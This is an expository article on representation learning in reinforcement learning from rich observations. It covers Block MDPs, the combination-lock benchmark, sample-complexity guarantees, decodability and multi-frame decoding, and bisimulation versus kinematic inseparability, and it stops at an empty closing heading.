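# Learning latent states from high-dimensional observations in reinforcement learning: methods, guarantees and spurious features

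## Background: learning to act from images

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Much of the classical theory assumes that the agent knows exactly which situation it is in. A robot with a camera, or a program playing a video game from the screen, receives an image instead, and two images of the same situation may differ in thousands of pixels. Research on learning latent states concerns how such an agent can use images and the consequences of its own actions to recover the few facts that determine what happens next.

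### States, policies and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses the episodic version, in which each episode lasts a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon, and then the environment resets.

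A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and its value V(π) is the average total reward it earns in an episode. Anyone who knows the transitions and rewards can compute the best policy by working backwards. At the last step, the best action in each state is the one with the highest reward. At the step before, it is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later value, and so on back to the start. This procedure, called dynamic programming, is fairly routine when the number of states is small. Learning is harder because the agent must find out the transitions for itself. It faces the problem of exploration, because it can find out what an action does in a state only by reaching that state and trying the action.

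Images add a second problem, because the agent receives only an observation x at each step and the state s behind it, called the latent state, stays hidden. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car. The positions and speeds of other vehicles and the colour of the traffic light matter for the next decision, but the camera also records irrelevant details such as the colour of the buildings and the kind of trees along the road. A representation, or encoder, is a learned function that turns observations into a compact code. A decoder is a representation that outputs the latent state itself, up to relabelling of the states. Most of the theory concerns Block MDPs, which have few latent states and in which each observation can come from only one of them, so a perfect decoder exists.

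### The combination lock

One small environment recurs throughout this literature because it makes exploration hard and the difficulty is easy to calculate. In the simplest form, which Foster and Rakhlin describe, the agent moves along a chain of H steps with the only reward at the end. At each step, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other makes the reward unreachable. An agent that acts at random reaches the reward with probability 1 in 2^H.

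Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) built a richer version in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, and it is the running example from here on. Their lock has H levels, with three states at each level and four actions. States 1 and 2 are good. State 3 is dead, meaning that every action there leads to state 3 at the next level. From a good state, one action leads to state 1 of the next level, another leads to state 2, and the other two lead to the dead state. The good actions are drawn at random, separately for each state. The only rewards are at the last level, where two of the four actions in each good state give a reward of 1 with probability one half.

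Half of the actions are therefore safe at every level, and of the 4^H possible action sequences 2^H can earn a reward. At H = 20 that is about a million sequences out of a trillion, so random play hits on a winning one about once in a million tries. (Since a winning sequence pays only half the time, the first reward takes about two million episodes on average.)

The agent receives a string of H + 3 bits instead of the number of its state. Three of the bits encode the state, and the other H are fresh coin flips. When H is 20, the agent reads 23 bits and is not told which 20 are noise. The coin flips are distractors, features of the observation that are irrelevant to the task.

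An agent can open this deterministic lock by memorising one winning sequence and ignoring its observations. Du and colleagues also used a stochastic form in which each good action leads, with probability 0.1, to the other good state. The good actions may be different there, so a memorised sequence becomes unreliable and the agent has to read its state from the bits. The blog post *HOMER* (2020), which explains the algorithm of that name in plain language, describes a harder later variant with ten actions and 100 steps. Random play succeeds with probability 10^-100, and a small immediate reward encourages the agent to enter the dead state. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) still uses the benchmark, in a version with an added limit on costs, where each observation is a stack of eight 84 × 84 images, or 56,448 numbers.

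### Why counting visits fails on images

If the agent could see its state, the lock would be easy to solve. At H = 20 there are at most 3 × 4 × 20 = 240 combinations of level, state and action. In the deterministic version, the agent can map all the transitions by trying each combination once, and can find which actions give reward by repeating those at the last level a few times. A few hundred episodes would therefore be enough, instead of a million.

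Algorithms for small MDPs achieve this by keeping counts. UCB-VI, a standard one, records the number of times n(s, a) that the agent has taken action a in state s at a given step. It estimates the transitions from these records and adds a bonus proportional to 1/√n(s, a) to the reward. The agent plans as though the bonus were real, which leads it to favour whatever it has tried least. Foster and Rakhlin prove that this method's losses grow only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions and the horizon. Occasional random actions are no substitute for this bonus. Du and colleagues gave ordinary Q-learning, which explores this way, direct access to the latent states, and it still could not open locks of 15 or more levels within 100,000 episodes.

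If the agent counts observations instead of states, the bonuses no longer guide its exploration. Each latent state of the 20-level lock can produce 2^20 different bit strings, slightly more than a million, so an agent that visited one state 100,000 times would have seen fewer than a tenth of them. Nearly every count is zero or one, nearly every bonus is at its maximum, and a string from the dead state looks as new as one from a good state. The problem is worse with camera images, where Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, note that the agent may never see the same observation twice.

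According to Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes when there are S states and A actions. Treating each observation of the 20-level lock as a state raises S from 3 to about 3.1 million. The number of episodes needed then grows by a factor of about a million, the same factor that clever exploration was supposed to save. Du and colleagues point out that some dependence on the number of states is unavoidable unless the environment has further structure and the algorithm exploits it. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) defines rich observations as those whose space is too large to enumerate.

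### Function classes and log|Φ|

The agent must generalise, treating a new image like earlier images that came from the same state. Data alone do not determine how to do this. By the no-free-lunch theorem, a learner that places no restriction on the functions it considers cannot predict well until its number of examples is comparable to the number of possible inputs. The learner therefore searches only a set of candidate functions fixed in advance. For decoders, this set is the decoder class Φ. It might contain all settings of a certain neural network or, for the lock, one decoder for each way of choosing which three of the 23 bits mark the state. The assumption that Φ contains a correct decoder is called realizability.

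The cost of searching a class grows with the logarithm of its size, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose for the moment that someone supplies the true state with each observation. A candidate that errs on more than a fraction ε of observations agrees with n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any of the bad candidates survives is then at most |Φ| e^(−εn). To push this below δ, it is enough to take

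n ≥ (log|Φ| + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples. The number of possible observations appears nowhere in the formula. There are 1,771 ways to choose three bits out of 23, so log|Φ| is about 7.5, and roughly 1,050 examples suffice for an error of 1% with 95% confidence. Squaring the size of the class would only double the first term. For classes with infinitely many members, such as neural networks with real-valued weights, other measures of capacity take the place of log|Φ|, and the reasoning is much the same.

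Taking the logarithm of the class size does not help much when the class contains every possible decoder. For the set of all ways to assign the 3.1 million possible strings to three states, the logarithm is about 3.5 million, so the learner is back to memorising observations. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, shows how severe this problem can be, using a variant of the combination lock. The decoder class there consists of every function that gives each latent state an equal share of the observations, so log|Φ| is exponential in H. With high probability, the learner never sees the same observation twice, so it can learn essentially nothing about which actions are good from the transitions it records and has to rely on rewards alone. Even though Li lets the learner restart episodes from a distribution that covers every state a policy could reach, which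 removes much of the difficulty of exploration, the number of episodes needed still grows exponentially with H.

Realizability is not enough either. Foster and Rakhlin report a result by Krishnamurthy and colleagues in which the learner has a list of S candidate environments, each with S states and two actions, and knows that the true one is on the list. The logarithm of the list's length is tiny, but the reward any algorithm loses over T episodes, compared with the best policy, grows in proportion to the square root of T times the smaller of S and 2^H, until it reaches the maximum possible loss. Such a class would be enough in supervised learning, but in reinforcement learning the environment itself must also be simple in some way. Most of the theory assumes that a small set of latent states lies behind the observations.

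### What a sample-complexity guarantee promises

The guarantees in this field share one form, which Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) state for images in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*. The user picks an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. Its sample complexity n(ε, δ) is the number of episodes that suffice. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where δ governs "probably" and ε governs "approximately". Steier traces the idea to Leslie Valiant's work on classification, which Strehl, Li and Littman later carried over to finite MDPs.

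The number of episodes needed typically grows with 1/ε² but only with log(1/δ), so halving the error takes four times as many episodes, while raising the confidence takes relatively few more. For images, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ask that n be polynomial in the number of latent states, the number of actions, H, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the logarithm of the size of the function class. They also ask that n not depend on the number of possible observations, which may be infinite.

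A polynomial bound describes how the number of episodes grows, and may be a poor guide to how many a particular problem needs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an algorithm for deterministic environments that needs on the order of MK²H⁶/ε³ episodes, times a logarithmic factor, for M latent states per level and K actions. For the 20-level lock with ε = 0.1, this comes to about three trillion episodes, more than the 1.1 trillion possible action sequences. At 100 levels, the formula gives about 5 × 10^16 episodes, compared with 10^60 sequences. Such bounds describe the worst case and are often loose, so experiments are still needed to find out how many episodes an algorithm takes in practice.

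A guarantee also holds only where its assumptions hold. *HOMER* treats this limitation as useful, because when an algorithm with a proof keeps failing, at least one of its assumptions must be false, and the developer can check them. When an algorithm has only done well in a few test environments and fails in the next one, the developer has no such list of assumptions to check.

### The circular difficulty

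The calculation of log|Φ| above assumed two things that the learner does not have: the true state of each observation and examples from every state. Without state labels, the learner must find a substitute in the transitions it records. It must also explore to collect examples from every state, so learning a decoder and exploration become intertwined.

Suppose the agent plays the 20-level lock at random and trains a decoder on the data it collects. The share of observations that come from a good state is one in two at level 2, one in 1,024 at level 11, and one in 524,288 at level 20. After 100,000 episodes, the agent has most likely never been in a good state at level 20. If so, every candidate in Φ that recognises the dead state fits the data there equally well. A decoder that labels every observation "dead" would be wrong on fewer than two observations in a million at this level, yet it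 would be useless for opening the lock. High accuracy on data from one policy is little evidence of accuracy on states that the policy rarely reaches.

Better exploration would correct the data, but it needs a decoder. The natural fix for count-based exploration is to count codes instead of images. *Representations and Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Singular Value Decomposition* (2023) does this by training a representation together with an approximate count based on it. The accuracy of these counts depends on the code. If the code merges a good state with the dead one, the good state may already have a count in the thousands when the agent first reaches it. A code that keeps the coin flips causes the opposite error, because every observation is counted as new.

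Misra and colleagues call these interlocking problems a central challenge of reinforcement learning, and they also arise in practical systems. *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (2021), which concerns deep networks trained on images, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which useful representations require diverse data, but an agent gathers diverse data only if its representation can distinguish new latent states from old ones. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) still treats the question of which representations should drive exploration as open. A theoretical paper, *Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Latent Dynamics* (2024), concludes that the agent must interleave the two tasks because neither can come first. In the lock, an agent at level 12 without a decoder cannot tell whether it is still in a good state, because no reward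 arrives before level 20 and every string of bits looks equally unfamiliar. But to learn that decoder, the agent must already have reached the good states of level 12 many times.

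## Decodability: when one observation reveals the state

An agent can learn to read the latent state from an image only if the image contains enough information to identify that state. Decodability is the assumption, made in Block MDPs, that every image does. Du and colleagues named the Block MDP, but several earlier papers had already used the model.

### The Block MDP

A Block MDP has a finite set of latent states, a finite set of actions and a set of observations that may be infinite. At each step, the environment draws an observation x from the emission distribution q(x | s), where s is the current latent state. The agent sees x but not s and picks an action a. The environment then draws the next state s′ from the latent dynamics p(s′ | s, a).

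The definition so far covers any process with hidden states. The last condition, the block assumption, is that no observation has positive probability under two different states. The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one for each state, and a function f*, the perfect decoder, maps each observation to the state whose block contains it. The agent does not know f*, p or q at the start.

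At each level of the 20-level combination lock, a block consists of the 2^20 strings that share one setting of the three state bits. The coin flips don't violate decodability, which requires only that no two states share an observation, however many observations each state can produce.

Decodability also makes the observations themselves Markov. The current observation x reveals the state f*(x), the next state depends only on that state and the action, and the next observation x′ depends only on the next state, which has to be f*(x′). Hence

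P(x′ | x, a) = p(f*(x′) | f*(x), a) · q(x′ | f*(x′)).

The formula doesn't depend on earlier observations, so the best policy needs no memory. A Block MDP is an ordinary MDP with an enormous number of states, almost all of them redundant. For one level of the lock, a table of transition probabilities between strings would have about 4 × 10^13 entries, while p has 36.

Without the block assumption, the process is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An observation may then be consistent with several states, so the agent has to keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each latent state given everything the agent has seen and done. Suppose the lock has a faulty sensor, which shows a good-looking string in the dead state 1% of the time and a dead-looking string in a good state 1% of the time. Under random play, only one visit in 524,288 to level 20 is to a good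 state, so when a good-looking string appears there, the chance that the state really is good is about 1 in 5,300. An agent that has followed known safe actions to level 20 can see the same string and be almost certain that it is in a good state. The probability of each state now depends on the history as well as the current string, so the observations are no longer Markov.

### Why the theory needs an assumption of this kind

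Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed that learning can fail badly when observations do not reveal the state. Their example is a combination lock, a chain in which one of K actions is correct at each level. Each level has a good state and a bad state that produce the same observation. An agent that chooses correctly at every level receives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + ε, and any other agent receives it with probability ½.

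The agent learns nothing until the end of an episode, and then it learns about only one of K^H action sequences. This is the same problem as finding the best of K^H slot machines, which takes on the order of K^H/ε² plays. With four actions, 20 levels and ε = 0.1, the constants in the proof give about 1.5 trillion episodes. With fewer episodes, every algorithm fails on some lock of this kind at least a third of the time.

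If the two states looked different, the same lock would be easy to solve. The agent could try all four actions at each level and pick the one whose result looked different from the other three. It would reach the last good state within 76 episodes and would need repeated trials only for the final action.

This hidden lock is otherwise simple. It has only 2H states and deterministic transitions, and the logarithm of the number of candidate policies is H log K, about 28 in the example. In a second version of the proof, the learner also receives a function class that contains the correct value function, but still needs a number of episodes exponential in H. Du and colleagues conclude that block structure is necessary for efficient learning if the reward may depend arbitrarily on the latent state.

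Krishnamurthy and colleagues propose an algorithm that works under a weaker assumption than disjoint blocks. Two states may share an observation as long as each action has the same long-run value in both, because the agent then doesn't need to know which state it is in. With disjoint blocks, no two states share an observation, so this weaker assumption holds for every possible reward. Disjoint blocks therefore suit algorithms that explore before anyone has specified a reward.

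### Where a single frame falls short

Decodability is plausible for many video games, where the pixels are enough to work out the game's internal state. It is also plausible for a robot whose view identifies its position, but position is rarely the whole state. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can tell its position but not its speed from one first-person camera image. The robot needs its speed to decide how hard to brake. Occlusion also breaks decodability when, for example, a pedestrian steps behind a parked van. The image is then the same as if the street were empty, but the two states require different driving. Sensor noise breaks decodability only when it makes the images of two states overlap, as in the lock with the faulty sensor.

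*To Distill or Decide?* tests the assumption on three simulated bodies, a two-legged walker, a humanoid and a dog. The researchers recorded 2,000 episodes of each and trained networks to predict the true state from the latest one to five images. Errors persisted throughout the episodes and were largest in the first few steps. The angular velocities of limbs were hardest to predict. The mean squared error was 0.82 for the angular velocity of the left ankle and 0.006 for the angle of the left elbow, on a scale where always guessing the average would score about 1. Limited data or imperfect training may explain some of the error. But at the start of an episode the networks had every image so far, so the early errors are evidence that the images are ambiguous.

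### Decoding from several frames

One remedy for the missing velocity is to let the agent look at several recent images. Efroni and colleagues call a process m-step decodable if the last m observations, together with the actions taken between them, determine the latent state. A Block MDP is the case m = 1. Practitioners had long used a similar method called frame-stacking, and the well-known early systems that learned Atari games from pixels used the latest four frames.

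If the window is long enough, the whole stack has the Markov property and can serve as the state of an ordinary MDP. However, this makes the counting problem much worse, because with O observations and A actions there are O^m A^(m−1) possible stacks of m frames. Two frames from one level of the lock give about 40 trillion stacks.

Efroni and colleagues avoid this dependence on O with an algorithm called m-GOLF. It keeps a set of candidate value functions that fit the data so far, follows the policy of the most optimistic one, and discards candidates as new data contradict them. An earlier method for fully observed problems works similarly, but m-GOLF also takes random actions for about m steps before it records each data point.

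The random actions solve a problem caused by memory. In a Block MDP, the future is independent of the past given the current state. A policy that remembers earlier frames breaks this independence, because its next action may depend on an image from before the current state. As a result, in a 2-step decodable example from Efroni and colleagues, OLIVE, an algorithm that solves Block MDPs, needs at least as many samples as there are observations. Taking random actions over the window lets the analysis restore the independence. The number of samples is then proportional to A^m · S, times the logarithm of the size of the function class and a polynomial in H and 1/ε, with no dependence on the number of observations.

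The factor A^m is unavoidable in general. In the hidden lock, the list of past actions reveals the state, so a lock of length m is m-step decodable, yet learning it still takes on the order of A^m/ε² episodes. With four actions, a window of four frames gives a factor of 256. If an object can stay hidden for 30 frames, the factor is about 10^18. These are worst-case figures, but they explain why the theory is much more useful for velocity, which needs two or three frames, than for long occlusions.

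*Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends its method to partial observability by assuming that a fixed window of frames determines the state and feeding that window to its networks. When a task requires longer memory, practical systems usually use recurrent networks, which update an internal summary at every step. *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (2026) describes such networks as implicit estimators of the belief state. Recurrent networks can in principle remember an object for as long as necessary, but they have no comparable guarantee.

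### Training with access to the true state

Some agents train in a simulator that provides the true state, though they will see only images once deployed. In privileged expert distillation, a popular method for this setting, an expert first learns to act from the true state, and a student that sees only images then learns to imitate the expert. When a window of frames determines the state exactly, an algorithm by Cai and colleagues avoids the factor A^m by using true states in training. *To Distill or Decide?* examines the case where decoding is only nearly perfect.

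Its model is the perturbed Block MDP, in which an observation comes from the correct block with probability 1 − δ and can otherwise be anything, including an image from another state's block. If an agent uses only the last L frames, its belief state differs from the full-history belief by at most 2√S (8δ)^(L/2) on average, where S is the number of states. The largest possible difference is 2. For three states and δ = 1%, the bound is 0.98 with one frame, 0.08 with three and 0.006 with five. An ordinary reinforcement learner can therefore reduce the harm from bad observations by stacking more frames, although its computation grows exponentially with L.

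How well distillation works depends on whether the latent dynamics are random. If they are deterministic, evidence from successive frames accumulates, and the student's loss is at most the sum of a term proportional to δ, regardless of episode length, and a term that shrinks as the window grows. Random dynamics can erase this evidence. In the extreme case, the environment draws a new state independently at every step, so earlier frames contain no information about the current state. The student then misjudges the state about as often as observations are bad, and over H steps its behaviour departs from the expert's by an amount that grows with δH, for any window length. The expert never had to act under uncertainty, so its actions are a poor guide to what an uncertain student should do. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem in the example because it can learn the best response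 to each image directly.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. On the three simulated bodies without added randomness, the best form of distillation, in which the student acts and the expert labels the situations it reaches, matched or beat reinforcement learning and converged faster. When the researchers added random noise to the motors, longer windows sometimes helped reinforcement learning but not distillation, and reinforcement learning's advantage over distillation generally grew with the noise. The best expert to imitate was often one trained with more motor noise than the student would face. Such an expert tends to act similarly in similar states, so the student's performance suffers less when it confuses two of them.

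The results for the dog task fit less well. The researchers estimated that using a short window instead of ten frames loses the most on this task, yet reinforcement learning came closest to the best performance there. The theory also assumes that bad observations occur independently from step to step. An object behind a wall may stay hidden for many frames, so longer windows may not improve performance as rapidly under occlusion.

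### States that no data can distinguish

Even with perfect decodability, a learned decoder can be correct only up to a relabelling of the latent states, because an agent that never sees the labels cannot know which good state of the lock the designer called state 1. Jedra, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs*, therefore count a decoder's errors under the relabelling that gives the fewest. The arbitrary labels do not make the policy worse, since it depends only on which observations share a latent state.

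The number of states can also be ambiguous. Misra and colleagues give an example with a single action and three latent states, one of which produces a certain group of images 80% of the time and other images the rest of the time. One could equally split this state into two, one for each group of images, with the environment entering the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. If both lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, the two descriptions predict the same data, so no amount of experience can show which is right.

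Jedra and colleagues state the condition exactly. Two states i and j are indistinguishable if, for every state s and action a,

p(s | i, a) = p(s | j, a) and p(i | s, a) = c · p(j | s, a)

for some constant c. In the example c is 4. If some action instead led to the two copies equally often, the ratio would vary and the agent could tell them apart.

Misra and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with a convention for what an algorithm should count as one state. A Block MDP is in canonical form if two observations belong to the same state exactly when they are kinematically inseparable, meaning that they share both forward and backward dynamics. Merging redundant copies of states puts any Block MDP in this form, so the convention excludes no environment.

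### How fast an agent can decode without a decoder class

If the decoder class Φ contains every possible decoder, the usual guarantees are no better than those for memorising observations. Jedra and colleagues study what an agent can achieve in this case with n observations. The block structure can still help, because observations from the same state have similar transitions in and out.

Jedra and colleagues consider T episodes of H steps in which the agent acts at random. They prove that the expected number of misclassified observations is at least roughly

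n · exp(−(TH/n) · I),

where I measures how different the states' transitions are and is zero when two of them are indistinguishable. The ratio TH/n is the average number of times each observation appears in the data, so errors can fall exponentially with repeated sightings but no faster. To classify every observation correctly takes about n log n / I steps. For a million observations and I = 1, that is about 14 million steps.

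Their algorithm's error rate matches this lower bound up to a constant in the exponent. The algorithm counts how often one observation follows another under each action, compresses these tables of counts, and groups observations with similar rows. It then repeatedly reassigns each observation to the state that best explains its transitions.

A small experiment with 100 observations, two states and three actions shows why the algorithm keeps the actions separate. One action usually keeps the state the same, another usually switches it, and the third moves to either state with equal probability. If the transitions are averaged over the three actions, they are identical for both states, so the states cannot be told apart. Given enough data, the algorithm still recovered the states exactly, except in occasional runs that began with a poor grouping.

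van Vuren, Sloothaak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes*, extend the analysis to an agent that earns rewards while it learns. They measure regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with the best policy. Their agent first explores at random and decodes the observations with the algorithm of Jedra and colleagues. It then switches to a count-based method, which can use smaller exploration bonuses because it pools the counts of all observations from the same state. Over T steps in total, its regret grows as √T + n, up to logarithmic factors, where the best earlier bound grew as √T + n². They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth in T and n across the environments they consider. The n is a one-time cost of learning the decoder, and the √T is the continuing cost of learning the latent dynamics.

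The bound multiplies n by a large factor, S³A + SH³, which is about 24,000 for three states, four actions and 20 steps. Both papers also assume that every action can lead from any state to any other with broadly similar probabilities, so random play soon visits every state. The combination lock violates this assumption because no action leads out of the dead state.

Even under such favourable conditions, the amount of data needed for decoding grows in proportion to the number of distinct observations. Steier reports that, with a suitable decoder class, learning the decoder instead multiplies the data needed by a factor polynomial in the number of latent states. An agent that learns from images needs such a class, because a camera may never produce the same image twice, which keeps TH/n below one however long the agent practises.

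## What a sufficient representation must preserve

Jedra and colleagues' condition for indistinguishable states has two parts, one about where the states lead and the other about how the agent reaches them. An agent doesn't always need both. How it should group observations depends on whether it is meant to act optimally for one known reward, plan for rewards that nobody has specified yet, or explore. A representation that is perfect for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

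### One building, three groupings

Suppose an agent starts in a lobby and takes two steps. From the lobby, going left leads to room A, going straight leads to room D, and going right leads to room B or room C with equal probability. In all four rooms, going left leads to a gold room. Any other action leads from A or B to a red room, and from C or D to a blue room. The agent sees many different images of each room, and no two rooms share an image, so this is a Block MDP.

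If the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the gold room, going left has value 1 in all four rooms and every other action has value 0. The agent can therefore act optimally with a representation that merges all four rooms.

If the reward moves to the red room, going straight is worth 1 in A and B but nothing in C and D. The code now needs two groups, {A, B} and {C, D}. These are enough for every reward that depends only on where the agent arrives, because A and B lead to the same places with the same probabilities, and so do C and D. (If an action could pay in A but not in B, the code would have to separate those rooms too.)

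To explore, the agent needs policies that together reach every room. One method is to train a policy for each group that reaches it as often as possible. This method fails with the groups {A, B} and {C, D}. Going left always reaches {A, B}, while going right reaches it only half the time, so the agent learns to go left. For the same reason, it learns to go straight for {C, D}. It never learns to go right, so if a reward is later offered for reaching B, none of its policies will take it there. The method works with the groups {A}, {B, C} and {D}. Rooms B and C can share a group because going right is the best way to reach either.

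| Purpose | Groups |
|---|---|
| Act optimally when only the gold room pays | {A, B, C, D} |
| Plan for any reward for arriving somewhere | {A, B}, {C, D} |
| Explore with one policy per group | {A}, {B, C}, {D} |

A single code that serves both planning and exploration must keep all four rooms apart.

### Abstractions for a known reward

A state abstraction is a grouping of states. Li, Walsh and Littman arranged the main ones in a hierarchy in 2006, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises it. The table lists them from finest to coarsest. An action value here is the expected total reward from taking an action and then following a given policy. Q-learning estimates the optimal action values directly from experience, and the greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimate.

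| What merged states share | Planning on the codes | Q-learning on the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between groups | Optimal | Optimal |
| Action values under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| Optimal action values | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but the greedy policy is optimal |
| The best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

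The finest of these is bisimulation. A grouping is a bisimulation if any two merged states x₁ and x₂ satisfy, for every action a and every group G,

R(x₁, a) = R(x₂, a) and P(G | x₁, a) = P(G | x₂, a),

where R is the expected immediate reward and P(G | x, a) is the chance that the next state belongs to G. The states need not lead to the same next state, only to the same group. *Transfer with Model Features in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates this with a grid of 30 rows and three columns, where every action in one column gives a reward of 1 and all other actions give nothing. The row never affects the reward, so bisimulation merges each column into one state and reduces 90 states to three.

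A representation that preserves only the optimal action values can merge more states than a bisimulation can. Suppose the same two actions are safe in both good states at some level of the combination lock, but each action leads to state 1 of the next level from one good state and to state 2 from the other. Both safe actions have the same value in either state, so the code can merge the two states. A bisimulation has to keep them apart unless it also merges the good states of the next level.

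*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a code determines the optimal action values and the probabilities of the next code, it also determines the expected reward. An action value is the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, so subtracting the value of what follows leaves the reward. Such a code is therefore a bisimulation, even if nobody trained it to predict rewards.

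Walsh and colleagues give an example in which each coarser abstraction drops another variable. Their agent moves on a grid, and its state also includes a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. The agent can change either one for a penalty. The penalty for changing the counter is always the same, so the counter's value affects nothing. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour, so an abstraction that preserves all the optimal action values must keep the colour, even though changing it is never the best action. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value needs just the two grid coordinates, and one that preserves only the best action needs a single coordinate. If d is 100, each grid position has 10,000 combinations of colour and counter. The abstraction that preserves action values reduces these to 100, and the two coarser abstractions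 reduce them to one.

The coarsest code, which preserves only the best action in each state, can express the optimal policy, but an agent using it may fail to learn that policy. Suppose the best action in each of two rooms is to press a button, and the reward is 1 in one room and 100 in the other. The code may merge the rooms, so an agent in the corridor outside expects the same reward through either door and may choose the wrong one. Dynamic programming and Q-learning can both have this problem because they calculate the value of earlier states from the values of later ones. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search over policies directly may still succeed.

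### Bisimulation without a reward

If the reward condition is dropped so that an agent can explore before anyone has specified a reward, a useless representation can satisfy the definition. The remaining condition requires only that merged states lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. Misra and colleagues point out that merging all observations into one group meets this condition, because every action leads from that group back to itself with probability 1. The next code is then perfectly predictable, but the code contains no information, and an agent that counts visits to codes would have none left to discover after one step.

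Many other groupings satisfy the reward-free condition, including the one that keeps every observation separate, so the condition alone does not favor a useful grouping. The same problem arises with neural networks. Ni and colleagues note that an encoder with a constant output trivially satisfies the requirement that each code predict the next. Training therefore has to combine this requirement with another, such as predicting rewards or action values.

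Adding the reward condition doesn't help an agent that has yet to find any reward. In the 20-level lock, every reward before the last level is zero, so the one-group code fits all the data until the agent reaches that level. Misra and colleagues cite a result by Modi and colleagues that learning a reward-sensitive bisimulation can, in the worst case, take a number of samples exponential in the horizon. Bisimulation remains useful when rewards are frequent. Later methods replace exact equality with bisimulation metrics, which measure how differently two states behave.

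### Forward and backward inseparability

A stricter condition on transitions avoids the collapse. Two observations x₁ and x₂ are forward kinematically inseparable if, for every action a and every next observation x′,

P(x′ | x₁, a) = P(x′ | x₂, a).

Forward inseparability compares the probabilities of individual next observations, whereas bisimulation compares the probabilities of groups of them. Merging all observations into one group therefore always satisfies bisimulation's transition condition, but it doesn't automatically satisfy forward inseparability. Apart from bisimulation's reward condition, forward inseparability is the finer relation.

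It is also the right condition for planning when the reward can be any function of the observation the agent arrives at. The value of an action is then the reward on arrival plus the value of continuing, averaged over next observations x′ with weights P(x′ | x, a). Two observations that share these probabilities therefore have the same action values for every such reward. If the probabilities differ for some x′, a reward for arriving at x′ alone gives the two observations different action values. In the building, this condition produces the groups {A, B} and {C, D}.

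Exploration depends on the reverse question of how the agent came to be where it is. Suppose that, before the current step, the pair of previous observation and action was (x, a) with prior probability u(x, a). Bayes' rule gives the probability of each pair once the agent sees where it has arrived. Misra and colleagues call x₁ and x₂ backward kinematically inseparable if these probabilities are the same after arriving at x₁ as after arriving at x₂, for every prior u. They prove that this is equivalent to the second half of the condition from Jedra and colleagues, applied to observations instead of states. For some constant c,

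P(x₁ | x, a) = c · P(x₂ | x, a)

for every previous observation x and action a. One observation may be much rarer than the other, but whatever makes one more likely makes the other more likely in the same proportion.

The paper's Lemma 1 states the consequence for exploration. Write P_π(x) for the probability that policy π visits x. If x₁ and x₂ are backward inseparable, then for any two policies π₁ and π₂,

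P_π₁(x₁) / P_π₂(x₁) = P_π₁(x₂) / P_π₂(x₂).

If one policy reaches x₁ three times as often as another, it also reaches x₂ three times as often. A policy's chance of visiting x₁ is the sum, over all previous pairs (x, a), of its chance of producing the pair times P(x₁ | x, a). Since P(x₁ | x, a) = c · P(x₂ | x, a) for every pair, this sum is c times the policy's chance of visiting x₂. The constant c comes from the environment and is the same for every policy, so it cancels in the ratio of the two policies' chances.

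A policy that visits x₁ as often as possible therefore also visits x₂, and every other observation in the group, as often as possible. The agent can find such a policy by giving itself a reward of 1 for landing anywhere in the group. Its chance of landing in the group is a fixed multiple of its chance of seeing any one member, so it cannot increase the total by visiting some members less often. In the building, a policy that goes right with probability p reaches B and C with probability p/2 each, so p = 1 is best for both. This fails for the group {A, B}, because going left increases the total but never reaches B.

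Observations from the same latent state are always backward inseparable, so the agent never needs more groups than there are latent states, even if there are infinitely many possible observations. Misra and colleagues' algorithm, HOMER, learns such a grouping while it explores.

A representation can be sufficient for exploration but not for acting, as in the harder lock used to test HOMER. Each good state has one good action out of ten, and that action leads to either good state of the next level with equal probability. The two good states are therefore backward inseparable at every level after the first, and two groups per level, good and dead, are enough for exploration. They aren't enough for acting, because the good actions of the two states differ at about 90 of the 100 levels. A policy given only the code "good" would have to use one action per level for both states, and its chance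 of reaching the final reward would be at most about 1 in 10^27. HOMER avoids this problem because its policies take the observation itself as input, and it uses the groups only as targets to reach.

At the levels of this lock where the two good actions coincide, the good states meet both the forward and backward conditions, so they are kinematically inseparable. HOMER's learned code merged them at level 8 of one such lock for this reason.

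### The cost of approximate preservation

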